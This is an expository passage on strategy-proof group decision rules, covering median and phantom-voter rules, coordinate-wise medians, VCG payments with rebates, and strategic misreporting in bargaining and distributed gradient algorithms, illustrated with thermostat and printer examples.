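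*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the theorem from a more general one about procedures of any kind, including those in which nobody states a preference. Among procedures that don't use chance, only trivial ones can guarantee every agent a strategy that is best whatever the others do. A group therefore cannot avoid the problem just by replacing reports with rounds of messages.

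### The median

The theorem assumes that agents may have any preferences, but preferences about temperature are usually single-peaked, meaning that each agent has one ideal temperature and likes a setting less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. An agent may still mind cold more than heat.

With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of agents, choosing the median of the reported ideal points is strategy-proof. In the thermostat example, the median is 20 degrees. Agent 3 would like a warmer room, but any report above 20 leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 20 can only lower it. Agent 1 would like a cooler room, but any report below 20 leaves the median unchanged, and a report above 20 can only raise it. Agent 2 already has its ideal temperature. The median is also Pareto optimal because it lies between the lowest and highest ideal points.

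*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* notes that groups cannot manipulate the median either. Agents who all want a warmer room cannot raise the median by changing their reports, and agents on opposite sides of the median cannot both gain from the same change.

Choosing the median gives agents no reason to misreport, but it does not minimise the sum of squared distances, which is 29 at the median of 20 degrees and 26 at 21 degrees. If the agents' costs are plain distances, the median also minimises their sum.

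Adding up the agents' preferred directions, each with length 1, leads to the median when there is an odd number of agents on a line. This counts in favour of the method, which Gupta and colleagues rejected as unfair. Agent 3's direction already points upwards with the full length allowed, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Under DiBS, an agent can still influence the decision by reporting a false ideal point, though not by rescaling its costs.

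Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the strategy-proof rules that treat the agents alike and always select a Pareto-optimal decision. Each rule takes the median of the N reported ideal points and N − 1 fixed ballots, often called phantom voters, which the group chooses in advance. Moulin assumed that the agents report only their ideal points, but Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, showed that this assumption follows from the other conditions.

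With three agents, the rule takes the median of their reported ideal points and two fixed ballots. Placing one ballot at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median of the reports, and placing both at the bottom gives the lowest report. If both ballots are at 21 degrees and the agents report 18, 20 and 25, the median of the five values is 21. The temperature stays at 21 unless all three agents want it warmer or all three want it cooler, in which case it is set to the ideal point closest to 21.

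If the decision does not have to be Pareto optimal, the group can use N + 1 fixed ballots. Four fixed ballots at 21 degrees would outnumber the three agents' ballots and keep the room at 21 even if all three agents preferred 18. Nobody could gain by lying, because no agent's report would affect the temperature.

Moulin also described rules that give some agents more power than others. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) writes them as

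min over all sets S of agents of max(highest ideal point in S, β_S),

where β_S is a fixed number for each set S, and adding agents to a set never raises it. For example, let β_S be the lowest possible setting if S contains agent 1 or both of the others, and the highest possible setting otherwise. The result is the lower of agent 1's ideal point and the higher of the other two. Agent 1 can therefore veto anything warmer than 18 degrees, but agents 2 and 3 can make the room cooler than that only if both want to.

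These results assume that agents may mind heat and cold unequally. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that more rules are strategy-proof if every agent's cost is symmetric, as squared distances are. Some of these rules jump between settings. For example, a rule for one agent could offer only 18 and 22 degrees and pick whichever is closer to the reported ideal point. An agent with a symmetric cost has no reason to lie, but an agent whose ideal is 19 and who hates the cold might prefer 22 to 18 and report 21 to get it.

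### Decisions with more than one number

The natural extension to a decision with several numbers is to take the median of each number separately. This coordinate-wise median is still strategy-proof if the agents' costs are Euclidean distances, because an agent's report for one number does not affect the others, and moving any number closer to the agent's ideal reduces that agent's cost.

But the coordinate-wise median may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose three agents have ideal points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three agents want each coordinate to be 0, so the median is (0, 0, 0), at distance 1 from every ideal point. The average of the ideal points, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is about 0.82 from each, so it dominates the median. The agents could reach it by all reporting it as their ideal point. As *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) mentions, the coordinate-wise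 median is strategy-proof for individuals but not for groups.

The problem does not arise in a plane with an odd number of agents. If the median were outside the convex hull of the ideal points, some line through the median would have all the ideal points strictly on one side. Let d be the direction perpendicular to the line that points towards that side. In each of the two coordinates, more than half of the agents have ideal points that equal the median or differ from it in the opposite direction to d. Two majorities always share at least one agent, and that agent's ideal point cannot be strictly on that side of the line. With three coordinates, the three majorities may have no agent in common, as in the example.

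*Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space* (Walsh, 2020) cites a stronger 1992 result by Peters and colleagues. In a plane with an odd number of agents, coordinate-wise medians are the only rules that are strategy-proof and always Pareto optimal and that treat all agents alike. With an even number of agents in a plane, or any number of agents in three or more dimensions, no rule has all three properties. The result applies to rules that must work for every possible set of ideal points, so a particular group may still avoid the conflict among these properties.

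Even in a plane, the group must choose its axes, and this choice can decide who benefits. In the printer example, with desks at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the usual axes put the printer at (0, 0), the first colleague's desk. If the group turns the axes by 45 degrees, the same rule puts it at (2, 2), equally far from all three desks. To keep the rule strategy-proof, the group must choose the axes before anyone reports a location.

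Minimising the total distance would avoid the choice of axes, but it is not strategy-proof. Walsh gives an example with agents at (0, 0), (0, 2), (12, 0) and (12, 2), where the total distance is smallest at (6, 1). If the agent at (12, 0) claims to be at (12, 2), the chosen point moves to (12, 2), which is 2 units from the agent's true location instead of about 6.

In *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) show that for an odd number n of agents in a plane, the coordinate-wise median gives a total distance at most √2 · √(n² + 1)/(n + 1) times the lowest possible total. This ratio is about 1.12 for three agents and approaches 1.41 for large groups. Three agents at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) produce the worst case, since the median (0, 0) has a total of 5 and the best point (0, 1) has a total of about 4.47. They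 also prove that no other strategy-proof rule that treats agents alike and makes no random choices has a better worst case.

### Charging agents for their influence

If the agents can pay money, the group can minimise the total cost and still make honesty the best policy. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, does this by charging each agent for the harm its presence does to the others. Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, express it in terms of costs. The group adopts the decision w* that minimises the total reported cost, and agent k pays

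Σ_{j≠k} J_j(w*) − min_w Σ_{j≠k} J_j(w),

where the J_j are the costs that the other agents report. The first sum is their total cost at the chosen decision. The second is the lowest total they could have reached without agent k.

| | Best temperature for the others | Others' cost there | Others' cost at 21 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 17 | 4.5 |
| Agent 2 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 25 | 0.5 |
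| Agent 3 | 19 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Agent k's cost plus its payment equals its true cost plus the others' reported costs, minus a number that its report cannot change. Agent k therefore wants the group to minimise the sum of its true cost and the others' reported costs, which the rule does if agent k tells the truth. If agent 3 reports 34, its own cost still falls from 16 to 1, but its payment rises from 8 to 50.

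The payments total 13 units, and in the basic mechanism this money must leave the group. If the agents shared it equally, each would have an incentive to raise the others' payments by lying. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) credits Cavallo with the idea of returning as much of the money as possible without creating such incentives. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) explains that a rebate creates no incentive to lie if it does not depend on the recipient's own report.

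In the thermostat example, such rebates can return all the payments collected. Each agent receives one sixth of the squared difference between the other two agents' ideal points. The rebates for agents 1, 2 and 3 are 25/6, 49/6 and 4/6, which add up to the 13 collected. On net, agent 3 pays about 7.3 and agent 1 about 0.3, while agent 2 receives about 7.7.

The rebates match the payments for any three ideal points, but only because the group knows that every cost is a squared distance. *On Optimal Linear Redistribution of VCG Payments in Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2008) cites the Green–Laffont theorem that, in general, no mechanism can combine strategy-proofness, the lowest total cost and payments that balance exactly.

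VCG also requires agents to measure their discomfort in money, which favours richer agents, and it is vulnerable to collusion. If agents 1 and 2 each report an ideal point three degrees too low, the temperature falls to 19 degrees. Without rebates, their combined costs and payments fall from 15 to 12. Agent 2 is 1.5 units worse off, but agent 1 gains 4.5 and can compensate agent 2.

### Distorted costs in bargaining

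If a bargaining rule ignores changes of unit, an agent can't gain by multiplying all its reported costs by a positive constant, but it can still gain from other kinds of misreporting. In the earlier tariff example, risk aversion lowered the candidate country's tariff from 1/2 to 1/3, so a risk-averse candidate has an incentive to claim that it isn't risk-averse.

Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian analysed this incentive in 1979 for two agents dividing a single good. Suppose an agent reports that a share x gives it a gain of u(x), where u(0) = 0 and u is increasing and concave, meaning that extra amounts never become more valuable as the share grows. The Nash solution is the division at which u′(x)/u(x) equals the corresponding ratio for the other agent. An agent that reports a higher ratio at every x gets a larger share. For a concave function the ratio is at most 1/x, and a straight line reaches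 this limit at every x. So each agent does best by reporting a straight line, whatever the other reports. The two then split the good equally, even if honest reports would have led to a different division.

An agent can also gain by misreporting its cost in other decisions. In Gupta and colleagues' example, two agents with costs x² and (x − 1)² choose a number between 0 and 1, and the Nash solution is 1/2. If agent 1 reports a cost of x instead of x², the solution moves to about 0.42, closer to agent 1's ideal point of 0.

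Agents can also lie about what would happen without an agreement. If nobody checks, agent 3 can falsely claim to own the heater from the earlier example. The Nash solution then rises from 21.2 to 22.1 degrees, and agent 3's true cost falls from about 14.3 to 8.4.

### False gradients and estimates in networks

Agents who run a distributed algorithm may never report a cost function, but they can still act as if they had a different one. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that multiplies all its gradients by a factor a greater than 1. If all N agents' costs are squared distances and the steps shrink towards zero, the agent's final distance from its ideal point is N/(a + N − 1) times what it would have been with honest gradients. With three agents and a factor of 10, this fraction is a quarter, so Agent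 3 would end up one degree from its ideal point instead of four, the same result as if it had reported 34 degrees.

An agent can also send false estimates. If agent 3 ignores its neighbours and sends 25 in every round, it eventually pulls the whole network to 25 degrees, even if it doesn't know the other agents' ideal points. Zhong and Angeli cite a 2018 result by Sundaram and Gharesifard that a single malicious agent can drive algorithms based on averaging to any value it chooses.

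Some algorithms defend against such attacks by filtering suspicious messages. But an agent can choose a false cost function and then follow the algorithm faithfully. Zhong and Angeli point out that this is very hard to detect, because the agent's messages look just like those of an honest agent with that cost function. Zhong and Angeli therefore use payments instead.

Their first mechanism is a distributed version of VCG. The agents run the algorithm once with everyone and then once with each agent left out, so three agents need four runs. For each run, a central unit collects the agents' final estimates and takes their coordinate-wise median. It then asks the agents for their costs at these medians and calculates the payments.

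The extra runs give agents a new way to sabotage one another. In the run without agent 1, the others can claim enormous benefits, so that agent 1's presence appears to do them great harm. Agent 1 may then owe so much that it prefers to withdraw and accept whatever the others decide. Zhong and Angeli show that, if agents can lie differently in each run, only one agent takes part in any equilibrium without random choices, and that agent decides the outcome alone. To prevent this, they have the central unit check whether an agent's gradients and reported costs in all the runs could come from a single convex function, and fine the agent if they could not.

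Chen and Wang's mechanism needs no central unit. In each round, every agent calculates

D_k = |next w_k − 2 (current w_k) + previous w_k|²

for itself and each neighbour. This measures how sharply an agent's estimate has changed course, and inflated gradients tend to increase it. Of any two neighbours, the one with the larger D pays the other an amount proportional to the difference. Both can check the sum, because they have already exchanged the estimates it depends on. Every payment goes from one agent to another, so no money leaves the group.

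Chen and Wang prove that if the other agents are honest, the amount of manipulation that can benefit an agent shrinks to zero over time, and the agent's total gain from lying stays bounded however long the algorithm runs. With convex costs, the agents still approach the minimum total cost. The guarantee against manipulation is weaker than strategy-proofness because it assumes that the other agents are honest, but Chen and Wang cite earlier work showing that strategy-proofness is unattainable without a central authority that has all the agents' information.

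The guarantee covers agents who inflate their gradients or add noise to them. Chen and Wang leave out agents who give their neighbours' estimates less weight, arguing that such agents would lose some of the benefits of learning together. This is plausible when the agents' ideal points are close, but when they conflict, an agent can gain more than it loses. In the earlier example, agent 2 gave agent 1 less weight and moved the outcome from 1 to 2, closer to its own ideal point of 3. The mechanism also does not protect against agents who want to disrupt the network regardless of their own costs. Such agents might even make money, because using very small gradients in their own updates can entitle them to payments from their neighbours.
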